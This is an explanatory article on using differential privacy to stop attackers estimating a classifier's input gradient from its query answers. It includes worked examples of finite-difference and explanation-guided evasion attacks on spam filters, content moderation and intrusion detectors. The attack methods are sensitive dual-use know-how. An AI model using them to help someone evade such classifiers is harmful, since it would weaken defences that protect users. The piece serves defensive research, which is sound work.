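# Differential privacy as a defence against gradient estimation from model outputs

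## How can an attacker use a model's answers, and what does differential privacy promise?

Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much anyone can infer about a secret from a randomised answer. Its inventors designed it for databases of personal records, but some researchers have since proposed using it to protect machine-learning models from attackers who study a model's answers to find inputs it gets wrong. Such an attacker wants to know the gradient, which describes how the model's output responds to small changes in the input. Even if the owner keeps the model on a server and hides how it works, an attacker can estimate the gradient from the answers alone. The proposed defence adds random noise to the answers and uses a theorem to set the amount, so the owner can state in advance how much an attacker could learn.

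### What comes back from a query

A classifier sorts inputs into classes, such as spam and ordinary mail. Many companies run classifiers as online services. A user sends an input x, represented as a list of n numbers, and receives an answer without seeing the model's parameters. The least informative answer is a hard label, which is the predicted class alone. Many services also return scores, the probability or confidence that the model assigns to each class. Bhagoji, He and colleagues give examples of commercial services that return scores, from IBM, Google and the image-recognition company Clarifai, in *Practical Black-box Attacks on Deep Neural Networks using Efficient Query Mechanisms*. A service may also supply an explanation, a list or map of how much each input feature contributed to that answer. For a photograph, the explanation is often a saliency map, an image of the same size that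 highlights the most influential pixels.

A query-based attack uses only these answers, and its difficulty depends heavily on which of them the attacker gets. Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023), in *SoK*, reviewed attacks on image classifiers and found that papers differ in what they assume the attacker knows. Two published figures for the number of queries needed may therefore apply to quite different attackers.

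The attacker's usual aim is an adversarial example: an input with a slight change that makes the model misclassify it. Random changes seldom work. In an image with thousands of pixels, most small changes barely move the score. The direction that raises it fastest is the input gradient,

∇f(x) = (∂f/∂x₁, …, ∂f/∂xₙ),

where f(x) is the score for one class and each entry is the rate at which that score rises as one feature increases. (Engineers use another gradient in training, which describes how the model's error changes with its parameters. An attacker on the query interface cares about the input gradient.) Anyone who has the parameters can compute it exactly and step against it until the prediction changes.

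### Measuring the gradient from outside

Without the parameters, the attacker can nudge one feature at a time and watch the score. Take a spam filter with two features, each on a scale from 0 to 1: x₁ is the density of suspicious words, and x₂ is how closely the message resembles the recipient's ordinary mail. Suppose the filter computes its spam score as

f(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(4x₁ − 3x₂ − 0.5)))

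and labels a message spam when the score exceeds 0.5. The spammer does not know this formula. The spammer's message sits at x = (0.6, 0.5), and the filter gives it a score of 0.599. With a step size μ of 0.01, four more queries are enough.

| Query (x₁, x₂) | Spam score |
|---|---|
| (0.61, 0.50) | 0.60826 |
| (0.59, 0.50) | 0.58904 |
| (0.60, 0.51) | 0.59146 |
| (0.60, 0.49) | 0.60587 |

The first two scores differ by 0.01922. Dividing by the distance between the two queries, 2μ = 0.02, gives 0.96 for the first entry of the gradient. The other two scores give (0.59146 − 0.60587)/0.02 = −0.72 for the second. The exact gradient of the formula is (0.961, −0.721), so the estimate is correct to two decimal places.

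The spammer now moves the message a distance r = 0.1 directly against the gradient, to (0.52, 0.56). The score drops to 0.475 and the message gets through. A move of the same length at right angles to the gradient, to (0.66, 0.58), would have left the score at 0.599. This difference matters more when there are more features, because in thousands of dimensions nearly every random direction is almost at right angles to the gradient.

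This method, two-sided finite differences, takes 2n queries to estimate one gradient. That is 1,568 queries for a 784-pixel handwritten digit from the MNIST data set and 6,144 for a small colour photograph from CIFAR-10, which consists of 3,072 numbers. An attack that takes several steps needs a new gradient at each step. Bhagoji and colleagues reduced the number of queries by nudging many features together, either in random groups or along the directions in which the data vary most. With groups of eight, a CIFAR-10 image needs 768 queries per gradient instead of 6,144.

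With savings of this kind, their single-step attacks needed 200 to 800 queries per image and reached success rates close to 90% when any wrong class counted as a success. Multi-step attacks took around 8,000 queries and succeeded almost every time. The researchers also attacked Clarifai's live content-moderation models, using images they chose themselves, and report a 95.2% success rate with around 200 queries and roughly a minute per image.

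### Random directions

The other common estimator gives up on measuring features in any order. The attacker draws B random directions u₁, …, u_B, each a list of n independent normal numbers with mean 0 and variance 1, and computes

ĝ = (1 / 2μB) · Σ_b [f(x + μu_b) − f(x − μu_b)] · u_b.

Quan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2022) build their attacks on this gradient estimator in *On the amplification of security and privacy risks by post-hoc explanations*. The attacker queries the model a small step μ forwards and backwards along each random direction u, weights u by the difference in score divided by 2μ, and averages over the B pairs of queries. For small μ, this weight is very nearly u·g, the component of the true gradient g along u. Each term of the sum is then approximately u(u·g), and since the entries of u are independent with variance 1, the terms average out to g.

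In the spam example, suppose the first random direction is (1.2, −0.5). The score difference is about 0.0303. Dividing this by 0.02 and multiplying by the direction gives an estimate of (1.82, −0.76), which has the right signs but the wrong proportions. A second direction, (0.3, 1.0), gives an estimate of (−0.13, −0.43). The average of the two estimates is (0.84, −0.59), which is already close to the true gradient.

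Quan and colleagues derive the total variance of the gradient estimate, summed over all n entries, as (n + 1)‖g‖²/B, where ‖g‖ is the length of the gradient and B is the number of query pairs. On a CIFAR-10 image, 100 pairs therefore leave an error about 5.5 times as long as the gradient. The estimate is still useful to an attacker who takes many small steps, because the cosine of the angle between it and the true gradient is about 0.18, whereas a blind guess would typically give 0.02, positive or negative. The attacker can also stop at any B, which finite differences one feature at a time do not allow. Prior knowledge of where the gradient probably lies reduces the variance. Explanations can help attackers by providing this knowledge, and Quan and colleagues report that some kinds reduce the number of queries tenfold.

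Returning only hard labels makes the attack harder but doesn't prevent it. The attacker replaces the score with +1 when the model predicts the class the attacker wants and −1 otherwise, then multiplies each random direction by its sign and averages the results. This only works near the boundary between two classes. At the spammer's starting point, a random nudge with μ = 0.01 would have to be eight standard deviations out to change the label, so every query would return "spam". The attacker has to find the boundary first and then move along it. Bhagoji and colleagues cite an earlier label-only attack that took up to 1.2 million queries per image.

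All the score-based versions are vulnerable to noise because they magnify tiny differences. Suppose the spam filter adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to every score. An ordinary user would hardly notice. But when the spammer subtracts one noisy score from another and divides by 0.02, each entry of the estimated gradient has an error of about 0.71, which is as large as the second entry.

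However, the spammer can easily reduce the error in two ways. One is to ask each question a hundred times and average the answers, which brings the error down to 0.07. The other is to widen the step to μ = 0.1, which achieves the same reduction without extra queries and adds a bias of only about one per cent from the curvature of the score. An owner who picks a noise level because it looks sufficient therefore doesn't know how much protection it will give against the next attacker. Differential privacy is a way of choosing the noise that comes with a guarantee of how much protection it gives.

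### The definition

Cynthia Dwork, Frank McSherry, Kobbi Nissim and Adam Smith introduced differential privacy in 2006 for organisations that publish statistics about people. Das and Mishra (2024), in *Advances in Differential Privacy and Differentially Private Machine Learning*, list census bureaus and companies among its current users. Smith explains in tutorial slides that if an agency publishes enough facts, each accurate enough, an outsider can reconstruct part of the underlying data. In *Differential Privacy*, a set of Columbia University lecture slides, Geambasu says that any satisfactory definition must hold up against an adversary who has side information and must survive repeated queries. The second requirement matters because an attacker can average repeated answers, as the spammer does with a hundred of them.

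Let M be a randomised procedure that takes a secret D and produces an output. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every pair of neighbouring secrets D and D′ and every set S of possible outputs,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

Neighbouring secrets are the pairs that the guarantee makes hard to tell apart. In the original use, they are two databases that differ in one person's record. The parameter ε bounds the ratio between the probabilities of the same outcome under the two secrets, so a smaller ε means more privacy. The parameter δ is a small allowance for outcomes where that bound fails.

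Suppose an attacker initially thinks D and D′ are equally likely, then sees one output with ε = 0.5 and δ = 0. The output can shift the odds by a factor of at most e^0.5, or about 1.65, so the attacker ends up at most 62% sure of either. Side information can change the attacker's starting odds but not this maximum factor. With ε = 5, the factor is about 148 and the attacker can become more than 99% sure, so the guarantee offers almost no protection.

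### Calibrating the noise

The amount of noise depends on the sensitivity, Δ, the most that the true answer can change between neighbouring secrets. When the answer is a vector, Δ here is a straight-line distance. The Gaussian mechanism releases the true answer plus normal noise, independent in each entry, with standard deviation

σ = Δ · √(2 ln(1.25/δ)) / ε.

By a standard theorem, the result is (ε, δ)-differentially private for ε below 1. Suppose a hospital wants to publish the share of its 1,000 patients who have a certain disease. Changing one record moves that share by at most Δ = 0.001. With ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.00001, the formula gives σ ≈ 0.0097. If the true share is 12%, the hospital will usually publish a figure within a percentage point or so of it, and the noise masks any single patient's contribution, which is at most a tenth of a point.

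The formula requires a finite Δ. A share meets this condition because one patient can change it by at most one thousandth. If one patient could change the true answer by any amount, no finite σ would be enough, so the owner would have to cap the answer before adding noise.

Post-processing cannot weaken differential privacy. Anything an attacker computes from the output, without using the secret again, satisfies the same bound with the same ε and δ. If h is the computation, then h(M(D)) is in S exactly when M(D) is in the set of outputs that h maps into S, and the definition already covers every set of outputs. A defender therefore doesn't need to guess which estimator the attacker will use. For example, Bhagoji and colleagues take logarithms of the scores before they estimate gradients, but if the scores were differentially private, the same bound would apply to their logarithms.

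Under composition, the privacy guarantee weakens as the number of answers grows. By the simplest rule, k answers that are each (ε, δ)-differentially private are together (kε, kδ)-differentially private. Ten statistics from the hospital, each at ε = 0.5, add up to ε = 5, which raises the attacker's ceiling from 62% to over 99%. To keep all ten within the original total, the hospital must run each at a tenth of ε and a tenth of δ. This raises σ to about 0.106, or nearly 11 percentage points of noise on a share of 12%. Under sharper rules, the total grows roughly with the square root of the number of answers, but the attacks described above use hundreds or thousands of queries per image.

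The definition does not specify what the secret is. In most machine-learning work, it is the training data. For instance, Patel, Shokri and Zick (2020), in *Model Explanations with Differential Privacy*, design explanations that reveal little about the data used to train the model or generate the explanations. Protecting this data is different from hiding the input gradient. If an owner trained the spam filter under differential privacy to protect people's mail but let it return exact scores, the four queries in the table would still work. A defence against gradient estimation has to treat the gradient, or something that determines it, as the secret and define which gradients count as neighbours.

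### The DAIS proposal

The proposal to do this came out of a defence research programme, the Distributed Analytics and Information Sciences International Technology Alliance (DAIS ITA), which ran from 2016 to 2021. It included the US Army Research Laboratory, the UK Defence Science and Technology Laboratory and an IBM-led consortium of universities and industrial laboratories. Military partners who share AI systems want to know why a system gave an answer before they rely on it, and researchers from IBM and the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) asked what those explanations might reveal.

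Their undated project page, DAIS ITA's *Efficient Attacks Using Side-channels*, lists as achievements a set of attacks that use explanations to save queries and a "provable defence" based on differential privacy. The defence is meant to minimise the advantage that explanations give an adversary in gradient estimation. The researchers say it reduces this advantage while maintaining the fidelity of explanations, meaning how well they describe what the model computes near the given input. They put the work at level 3, which means a laboratory proof of concept if they are using the usual nine-level scale of technology readiness.

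The public description of the defence contains no theorem, values of ε, δ or σ, definition of neighbouring secrets, attack success rates or measurement of fidelity. Its two references do not supply these details. One is the paper by Patel and colleagues, and the other is a 2016 paper by Martín Abadi and colleagues on adding noise to training gradients, which again protects the training data.

The same text appears in the programme's final report, which DAIS ITA (2021) wrote in September 2021 and updated in April 2022, so the claim dates from April 2022 at the latest. Quan and colleagues, who work at UCLA and IBM, published the attacks in full in June 2022. They acknowledge funding under the agreement number on the cover of the DAIS report. Their attacks use explanations to find adversarial examples, to detect whether a record was in the training data and to copy the model. They do not present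 the defence, but they advise operators to weigh the risk of each type of explanation before choosing one.

No later paper seems to have supplied what is missing. The first author's list in the computer science bibliography dblp, *Pengrui Quan*, runs to January 2026. Its only entry on explanations is the 2022 preprint, with no journal version. The IBM co-author's dblp list, *Supriyo Chakraborty*, runs to August 2024 and has no paper on the defence either. The programme counted 233 internal conference papers among its output, and a write-up may exist there, but no full text has turned up in public.

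Quan and colleagues measure the advantage from explanations as a reduction in the variance of the estimated gradient, so one guess is that the missing theorem would set a lower bound on that variance when the explanation carries noise. For now, the only support for calling this a "provable defence" is the researchers' own summary. Readers who want to know what such a defence could guarantee have to derive it from the standard theorems and look for evidence in published work on related defences.

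## How much does an explanation help an attacker estimate the gradient?

A service that returns a saliency map with each answer often returns the gradient itself, or something close to it. The simplest saliency map is a picture of the input gradient, in which the brightness of each pixel represents one entry of ∇f(x). If the spam filter from the previous section returned this kind of explanation, the spammer would receive (0.961, −0.721) for the message at (0.6, 0.5). The spammer would then have the exact gradient after one query instead of an estimate after four.

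The saving grows with the number of features. A classifier trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, usually takes images 224 pixels square with three colour values per pixel, so n = 150,528. At that size, one gradient map replaces the 301,056 queries that two-sided finite differences would take to measure one gradient.

Most explanations are not the exact gradient, though. Some methods average gradients over several inputs or discard the signs. Even a plain gradient map may show the gradient of the logit, the raw class score before conversion to a probability. The probability of "cat" also falls when the raw score for "dog" rises, so the probability's gradient points in a somewhat different direction. How much an explanation helps the attacker depends on the angle θ between it and the gradient. The two point the same way when cos θ is 1, and the explanation gives no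 help with the direction when cos θ is 0.

### The baseline with scores alone

For an ImageNet image and B = 1,000 query pairs, the variance formula for random directions, (n + 1)‖g‖²/B, gives 150.5‖g‖², so the error is about 12 times as long as the gradient. Nearly all of this error is perpendicular to the gradient, so the cosine between the estimate and the gradient is about 1/√(1 + 150.5), or 0.08. *Improving Black-box Adversarial Attacks with a Transfer-based Prior* (Cheng, Dong and colleagues, 2019) analyses a slightly different estimator with q random directions. Its theorem implies a cosine of √(q/(n + q − 1)), which is also about 0.08 for q = 1,000.

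The cosine between the estimate and the true gradient is about 0.08. This is about 30 times better than a blind guess, but a small step along the estimate changes the score by only 8% as much as an equally long step along the true gradient. Raising the cosine to 0.5 would take about 50,000 pairs of queries, or 100,000 queries in total, and the attacker needs a new estimate after every step.

Hard labels lower the cosine less than one might expect. They hinder an attacker more by requiring it to find the class boundary first. *Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-label Attacks with Transfer-based Priors* (Ma, Xu and colleagues, 2025) analyses hard-label attacks that estimate how the distance to that boundary changes with direction. For 1,000 random directions on ImageNet-sized images, its formula gives an expected cosine of 0.065.

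### Mixing in the explanation

Quan and colleagues use the explanation to tilt the random directions. Let e be the explanation, rescaled to length 1. Each random direction u becomes

w = √λ · u + √(1 − λ) · e,

where λ is a number from 0 to 1. At λ = 1 the attacker ignores the explanation, and at λ = 0 every direction is the explanation itself. The rest of the estimator stays as it was.

On average, the new estimate equals λg + (1 − λ)(e·g)e. The part of the gradient that lies along the explanation survives in full, while everything at right angles to it shrinks by a factor of λ. This shrinkage is a bias, an error that extra queries do not remove. Its squared length is

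(1 − λ)² · ‖g‖² · (1 − cos²θ),

which is zero for an explanation that points exactly along the gradient and largest for one at right angles to it.

The variance moves the other way, from its score-only value at λ = 1 to zero at λ = 0, where all B directions coincide. For values in between, Quan and colleagues print a formula that omits a term proportional to n. Working through the expectation gives

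[λ²(n + 1) + λ(1 − λ)((n + 2)cos²θ + 1)] · ‖g‖²/B,

where they have 4λ(1 − λ)cos²θ as the second term. Their version makes mixing look better than it is. When the explanation points along the gradient, every score difference is large, and it magnifies the random part of w along with the useful part. Their qualitative conclusion survives the correction, since the variance still falls steadily as λ falls.

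The following figures are for an ImageNet image, B = 1,000 and an explanation whose cosine with the gradient is 0.5. Bias and variance are in multiples of ‖g‖².

| λ | Squared bias | Variance | Cosine of the estimate with the gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 150.5 | 0.08 |
| 0.5 | 0.19 | 47.0 | 0.09 |
| 0.1 | 0.61 | 4.9 | 0.14 |
| 0 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.50 |

This attacker does best by following the explanation alone and ignoring the random directions. Cheng and colleagues worked out when that is true in general. Their prior came from a surrogate, which is a model of the attacker's own that resembles the target and whose gradient the attacker can compute exactly, but the same mathematics applies to an explanation. With 1,000 random directions at ImageNet size, their formula implies that a prior with a cosine above about 0.11 does better alone than in any mix with those directions. So an explanation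 that someone trying to understand the model would consider rather poor can still help an attacker more than a thousand queries.

### The 2022 experiments

Quan and colleagues tested this on ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, with 100 ImageNet photographs that it classified correctly. They ran one set of attacks with scores and another with hard labels. The score attacks succeeded if the model assigned any wrong class to an image within a straight-line distance of 1.25 from the original. If pixels run from 0 to 1, a change of that size spread evenly over the image's 150,528 numbers alters each by less than one brightness level, which helps to explain why the attack without explanations did so badly. The hard-label attacks had to produce a particular wrong class, but were allowed a distance of up to 12.5.

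The table gives attack success rates in per cent. SmoothGrad averages the gradient over several noisy copies of the input. Integrated Gradients averages it along a straight path from a blank baseline image to the input, then multiplies each entry by the pixel's distance from the baseline.

| Explanation returned | Scores, 1,000 queries | Scores, 8,000 queries | Hard labels, 1,000 queries | Hard labels, 8,000 queries |
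|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.7 | 20 | 1.7 | 18.6 |
| Gradient | 76.7 | 83.3 | 61.0 | 100 |
| SmoothGrad | 26.7 | 26.7 | 68.8 | 98.3 |
| Integrated Gradients | 23.3 | 23.3 | 23.8 | 76.3 |
| Gradient, absolute values | 10.0 | 46.7 | 1.7 | 55.9 |
| SmoothGrad, absolute values | 17.7 | 48.6 | 1.7 | 32.2 |
| Integrated Gradients, absolute values | 6.7 | 33.3 | 1.7 | 32.2 |

With a plain gradient explanation, the score attack did far better after 1,000 queries than the attack without explanations after 8,000. The tenfold reduction in queries that Quan and colleagues report applies to explanations close to the gradient. Part of the gain doesn't depend on their method. Cheng and colleagues' older attack reached 50% at 1,000 queries when Quan and colleagues gave it the same gradient explanations.

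The rates may rest on only about 30 images for scores and 59 for hard labels, since most of the percentages are multiples of one thirtieth and one fifty-ninth respectively. A jump from 2 images in 30 to 23 in 30 is still far beyond chance, but a difference like the one between 20% and 23.3% is a single image and isn't meaningful.

There is also a gap between the theory and the experiments. Quan and colleagues fixed λ at 0.9. Under the corrected formula, even a perfect explanation then lowers the variance by only a tenth, which is equivalent to about 11% more queries, far short of ten times as many. The likely reason for the gap is that the formula assumes random directions of length about 388 (the square root of n) but an explanation of length 1. If the experiments used random directions of about length 1 as well, the explanation dominates the estimate even at λ = 0.9, and the estimate's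 cosine with the true gradient is roughly cos θ/√(1 + 9/B). An explanation with a cosine of 0.5 then gives the attacker an estimate with a cosine of 0.48 after only 100 pairs, against 0.03 from scores alone.

On this reading, more queries can barely raise the cosine above the explanation's own. This fits the scores columns for SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients, where the success rate is the same at 1,000 and 8,000 queries. Quan and colleagues also attribute the plateau to bias. By 8,000 queries, the attack without explanations does almost as well as the one using Integrated Gradients.

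### Why some explanations help little

Many saliency maps show absolute values because they look cleaner, and this hides the sign of each gradient component from the attacker. In the spam example, the absolute map is (0.961, 0.721). The spammer learns that the density of suspicious words matters more than resemblance to ordinary mail, but not that the two push the score in opposite directions. Moving the message a distance of 0.1 against the absolute map takes it to (0.52, 0.44), where it scores 0.565 and is still classified as spam. A move of the same length against the true gradient brought the score down to 0.475.

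When the gradient has thousands of dimensions and a mixture of signs, its cosine with an absolute map is close to zero, so the map is useless as a direction. The map does show which features have the most influence, so Quan and colleagues kept the random directions but made them larger on the features with large absolute values. If nine tenths of the pixels in an ImageNet image had no influence at all, leaving them out would raise the cosine between the gradient and an estimate from 1,000 query pairs from 0.08 to 0.25. Real maps don't separate pixels so cleanly. Quan and colleagues found that their method reduced the number of queries by a factor of three to five with scores and about two with hard labels. The reduction could be larger for networks trained on adversarial examples to make them more robust. *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks* (2026)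 compares the maps of such networks, which concentrate on a few pixels, with the noisy maps of ordinary ones.

Grad-CAM removes more information about the gradient. It highlights the regions that mattered to a prediction by enlarging a coarse grid from one of the network's last layers (7 by 7 cells in a standard ResNet-50) to the size of the image. All the pixels in a cell get similar values and none of the values is negative, so an attacker can see that a dog's face mattered, but not which of its pixels to brighten and which to darken. LIME fits a simple model, usually a linear one, to the predictions for many altered copies of the input. For photographs, it normally makes these copies by switching whole patches on and off, so it too lacks pixel-level detail and returns one weight per patch. Guided Backprop keeps the full resolution but discards negative signals as it works back through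 the network, and the result can point well away from the gradient.

Using Grad-CAM or Guided Backprop maps directly as a direction made the hard-label attacks worse than having no explanation. Scaling the random directions by Grad-CAM, Guided Backprop or LIME maps helped only slightly. But Quan and colleagues made better use of explanations by fitting a surrogate until its explanations resembled the target's, then using the surrogate's gradient. With scores, this cut the number of queries by a factor of two to three for Grad-CAM and Guided Backprop. For SmoothGrad, it raised success at 1,000 queries from 26.7% to 60%. A map that seems useless as a direction can therefore still leak some information about the gradient when it is used to fit a surrogate.

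In *SoK: Privacy Attacks on Machine Learning via Explainable AI*, Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday (2026) reviewed 25 studies of other attacks that use explanations, including attempts to copy a model. They concluded that the risk depends on how faithfully an explanation preserves the signal the attacker needs. The name of the explanation method is therefore not a reliable guide to the risk. They also point out that a single LIME explanation can involve many evaluations of the model on the server, so an attacker who pays for one query may receive the results of many.

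### Explanation-guided attacks since 2022

Later studies mostly use explanations to identify important features, without estimating a gradient. *XSUB* (Vu, Lai and Nguyen, 2024) uses SHAP, which divides a prediction among the input features by averaging what each one adds to different combinations of the others. The attack replaces the most important pixels of an image with the most important pixels of an image from another class. It needs the same number of queries for any image size, which is an advantage over random directions.

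On CIFAR-10, the attack by Vu and colleagues succeeded on 10.30% of images when it replaced a single pixel. The rate reached 79.62% only when they amplified the change a hundredfold. A pixel altered that much lies far outside the range that an ordinary image file can store, and their formula doesn't bring it back into range. With 90 pixels and an amplification of at most three, the attack succeeded on 96.01% of images, but changes to that many pixels are visible in a picture that has only 1,024. Vu and colleagues compare their attack with an earlier explanation-guided one, which had a success rate of 28.87% against models it could only query. They don't report the success rate when the same amplification is applied to a randomly chosen pixel.

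*When Explanations Help Attackers* (Mangiacapre, Nascita and colleagues, 2026) compares explanation-guided changes with random ones on a network intrusion detector. The detector reads six properties of each of the first ten packets in a connection and labels the connection benign or malicious. The researchers used SHAP on 100 malicious connections to find the most influential of these 60 inputs. When they changed that one input in a separate set of 100 malicious connections, the detector labelled 94% of them benign. When they instead picked up to three inputs at random and tried them one at a time, it labelled 54% benign.

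The explanation helped, but the detector was easy to fool even without it. The detector's most influential input had a value that was common in the benign traffic and absent from the malicious traffic, which may be a quirk of the laboratory network that produced the data. Mangiacapre and colleagues also computed the explanations themselves, with access to the model. *Xai-driven black-box adversarial attacks on network intrusion detectors* (Okada, Jmila and colleagues, 2025) reports that query-only attacks in a real network evaded several detectors at high rates, and that the malicious traffic still worked.

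SHAP values can also stand in for the gradient when the attacker has full access to the model. *Adversarial Evasion Attacks on Computer Vision using SHAP Values* (Mollard, Becker and Röhrbein, 2026) compares a SHAP-based attack with the fast gradient sign method, a standard attack that moves every pixel by the same amount in the direction of its gradient's sign. The SHAP attack caused more errors on three of four image data sets (73% against 52% on animal faces, for example) and fewer on the fourth (89% against 98%). The researchers judged by eye whether the changes were equally hard to notice, so the SHAP attack may have been allowed larger changes. Still, this is evidence that an explanation can guide an attack without being a gradient.

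None of these studies repeats the 2022 experiment against a stronger baseline, so it is unclear how much of the tenfold saving to expect today. Oksuz and colleagues argue for comparing the same attacker with and without the explanation, holding everything else fixed. Quan and colleagues' main baseline is an attacker with no prior knowledge. Real attackers can often download a surrogate, and surrogates have become more useful. Ma and colleagues attacked another ImageNet classifier using only hard labels. After 2,000 queries, the average distance between the adversarial examples and the original images was 21.2 with no surrogate, 7.1 with one and 5.4 with five.

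*One Surrogate to Fool Them All* (2025) reports a similar gain on an ImageNet ResNet-50. Using a surrogate to choose the starting point cut the average number of hard-label queries from 10,522 to 2,350, and half of the attacks succeeded within 12 queries. Those attacks could change each image up to about twice as much as the 2022 hard-label attacks, so the numbers aren't directly comparable. Quan and colleagues included one hard-label attack that used five surrogates, and it reached 39% at 8,000 queries, compared with 100% with gradient explanations, but that attack dates from 2020. For an attacker with a good current surrogate, a Grad-CAM map or a list of absolute values may add very little. A plain gradient map would still add a lot, because it gives the target's own gradient, which no surrogate matches exactly.

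## What does the privacy guarantee cover when the secret is a gradient?

If an owner calls a service "differentially private with ε = 0.5" without stating which secrets count as neighbours, the most important part of the claim is missing. Differential privacy limits how well an attacker can distinguish neighbouring secrets, and the owner chooses which secrets are neighbours. A service can therefore meet the definition for one kind of secret and reveal another completely. Partly for this reason, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and Lefkovitz, 2025) warns about common pitfalls and lists several factors to consider when judging such a claim.

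Machine learning researchers define neighbours in at least four ways. In the table, "cannot tell apart" means cannot distinguish beyond what ε and δ allow for one answer.

| Neighbouring secrets | What an attacker cannot tell apart | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| Two training sets that differ in one record | Whether that record was in the training data | The finished model's input gradient and adversarial examples |
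| Two inputs at most r apart | Which of the two inputs produced a noisy answer | Changes larger than r, the training data, and the average answer to a repeated query |
| Two gradients or explanations | Which of the two vectors lies behind a noisy release | Exact scores from the same service, and what repeated releases add up to |
| Two possible labels of a point near the decision boundary | Which side of the boundary the point is on | Exact answers further from the boundary |

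The guarantee is usually defined for two training sets that differ in one record. *Rethinking the Security of DP-SGD* (2026) describes it as a game in which a challenger runs a round of training on either of two data sets, only one of which includes a certain person. The adversary sees the result and has to guess which data set was used. Google trained its large language model VaultGemma with this kind of protection. However, Oksuz and colleagues point out that the protection doesn't cover a new user's query, which isn't a training record, and doesn't stop a competitor from copying the model.

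The term "private explanation" can mislead in the same way. Patel and colleagues fit a linear explanation to m data points that the model has labelled, and they define neighbouring data sets as those that differ in one of these points. With more points, each one affects the explanation less, so the method needs less noise. They prove that the private explanation's excess error, compared with the best linear explanation, shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/(mε). With enough data, the owner can therefore release an almost exact explanation under a strong guarantee. The guarantee protects the people in the data set, but the accurate explanation also helps an attacker who wants the gradient.

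To hide the explanation, the owner has to treat explanations as neighbours, as XRand does when it randomises which features an explanation reports as most important. The protection then depends on how far apart two neighbours can be. Suppose the owner of the spam filter adds noise to its gradient, (0.961, −0.721), with ε = 0.5 and δ = 0, and counts two gradients as neighbours if they are at most 0.25 apart. The opposite gradient, (−0.961, 0.721), is 2.40 away, or ten steps between neighbours. Each step multiplies the limit on the odds by e^0.5, so the limit is the same as at ε = 5, and an attacker can become more than 99% sure which way the score rises. Under local differential privacy, any two possible gradients are neighbours, so the attacker could be at most 62% sure even between opposite gradients, but the owner would have to add much more noise.

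Treating nearby inputs as neighbours has a different purpose, which is to keep predictions stable rather than to hide which input a user sent. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls this metric differential privacy and describes the use of privacy here as "conceptual rather than sociological". If two nearly identical photographs produce almost the same distribution of answers, their average scores can't differ much either. PixelDP uses this to prove that no small change to an input will alter a prediction, and *Revisiting Certified Defense with Differential Privacy on Vision Transformers* (2026) extends the method to a newer type of image classifier. An attacker who repeats queries can still learn the average score and estimate its gradient, but following that gradient for a distance of up to r can only change the average by a limited amount.

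Boundary privacy, a defence against model copying, randomises labels only in a zone around the decision boundary. In the version that *A Framework for Understanding Model Extraction Attack and Defense* (2022) describes, the service flips nearly half the labels in the zone at ε = 0.01. According to *Recent Advances of Differential Privacy in Centralized Deep Learning* (2023), a later attack defeats this defence unless the service stores and reuses its answers.

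### Why private training leaves the gradient exposed

The usual way to protect training records is DP-SGD, short for differentially private stochastic gradient descent. It adds noise to the training gradients, not to the input gradient. At each step, the algorithm draws a batch of b records, computes the training gradient gᵢ of each, and shortens any that are longer than a limit C:

ḡᵢ = gᵢ / max(1, ‖gᵢ‖/C).

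With C = 1, for example, a training gradient of (3, 4), whose length is 5, becomes (0.6, 0.8). The algorithm adds up the clipped gradients, adds normal noise with standard deviation σ = zC to each entry, and moves the parameters θ against the result:

θ ← θ − (η/b) · (Σ ḡᵢ + noise),

where η is the learning rate and z is the noise multiplier.

Clipping makes the sensitivity finite, because adding or removing one record changes the sum by at most C, whatever the record contains. z determines how well the noise hides that change. The total ε comes from composition over all the steps and depends on z, the batch size, the data set size and the number of steps. It doesn't depend on C, because the noise grows in proportion to C. Tursynbek, Petiushko and Oseledets (2020), in *Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy*, trained a network on the 60,000 MNIST digits with z = 1.3 and C = 1, and reported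 a total ε below 5 for δ = 0.000001.

This guarantee holds even if the owner publishes every parameter of the finished model. Anyone with the parameters can compute the input gradient exactly, so the guarantee does not hide the gradient.

An attacker who can only query the model can still closely estimate its input gradient from exact scores, because the parameters stay fixed once training ends. Where the score is smooth, the error of two-sided finite differences shrinks in proportion to μ², where μ is the step size, until rounding error dominates. The attacker still can't tell from this gradient whether a given person's record was in the training data.

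Bu and Zhang (2022) make the same distinction in *Differentially Private Optimizers Can Learn Adversarially Robust Models*. Private training gives a guarantee for each training sample, while a certified defence such as PixelDP applies the same mathematics to pixels.

### Are privately trained models harder to fool?

Early experiments mostly suggested that private training makes models more vulnerable to adversarial examples, though it could have protected them by accident, for instance if the noise kept a model from relying on fragile details. On unaltered MNIST test images, Tursynbek and colleagues' ordinary network was 99.1% accurate and their private one 96.5%. They then attacked both with projected gradient descent (PGD), which computes the input gradient from the parameters and takes many small steps along its sign. When PGD could change each pixel by up to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1,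 accuracy fell to 80.4% for the ordinary network and 60.9% for the private one. The private network's decision boundary was also more sharply curved and, on average, 16% closer to the images.

Some other combinations of noise and clipping seemed to make private networks more robust. Boenisch, Sperl and Böttinger (2021), in *Gradient Masking and the Underestimated Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy*, suspected that those networks looked robust only because the earlier tests all relied on gradients. They trained two small network designs on MNIST, with z between 0 and 3 and C between 1 and 10. In each experiment, they attacked 1,000 test images that the network had classified correctly.

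They also used two attacks that work differently from PGD. The Carlini–Wagner attack searches for the smallest change that makes the model misclassify an image. Boundary Attack starts from a misclassified image and moves along the class boundary towards the original. It uses only hard labels, so it needs no more access than a query-based attacker has. The table shows the results for one of the two designs, using Euclidean distance.

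| Training | Boundary Attack success at distance 1 | Boundary Attack success at distance 2 | Distance at which Carlini–Wagner reached 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 19.1% | 83.2% | 1.20 |
| z = 1.3, C = 1 | 21.6% | 70.9% | 1.37 |
| z = 1.3, C = 3 | 26.6% | 77.6% | 1.17 |
| z = 1.3, C = 5 | 51.3% | 94.2% | 0.80 |
| z = 1.3, C = 10 | 86.9% | 99.9% | 0.45 |
| z = 2, C = 10 | 98.3% | 100% | 0.29 |
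| z = 3, C = 10 | 93.6% | 100% | 0.50 |

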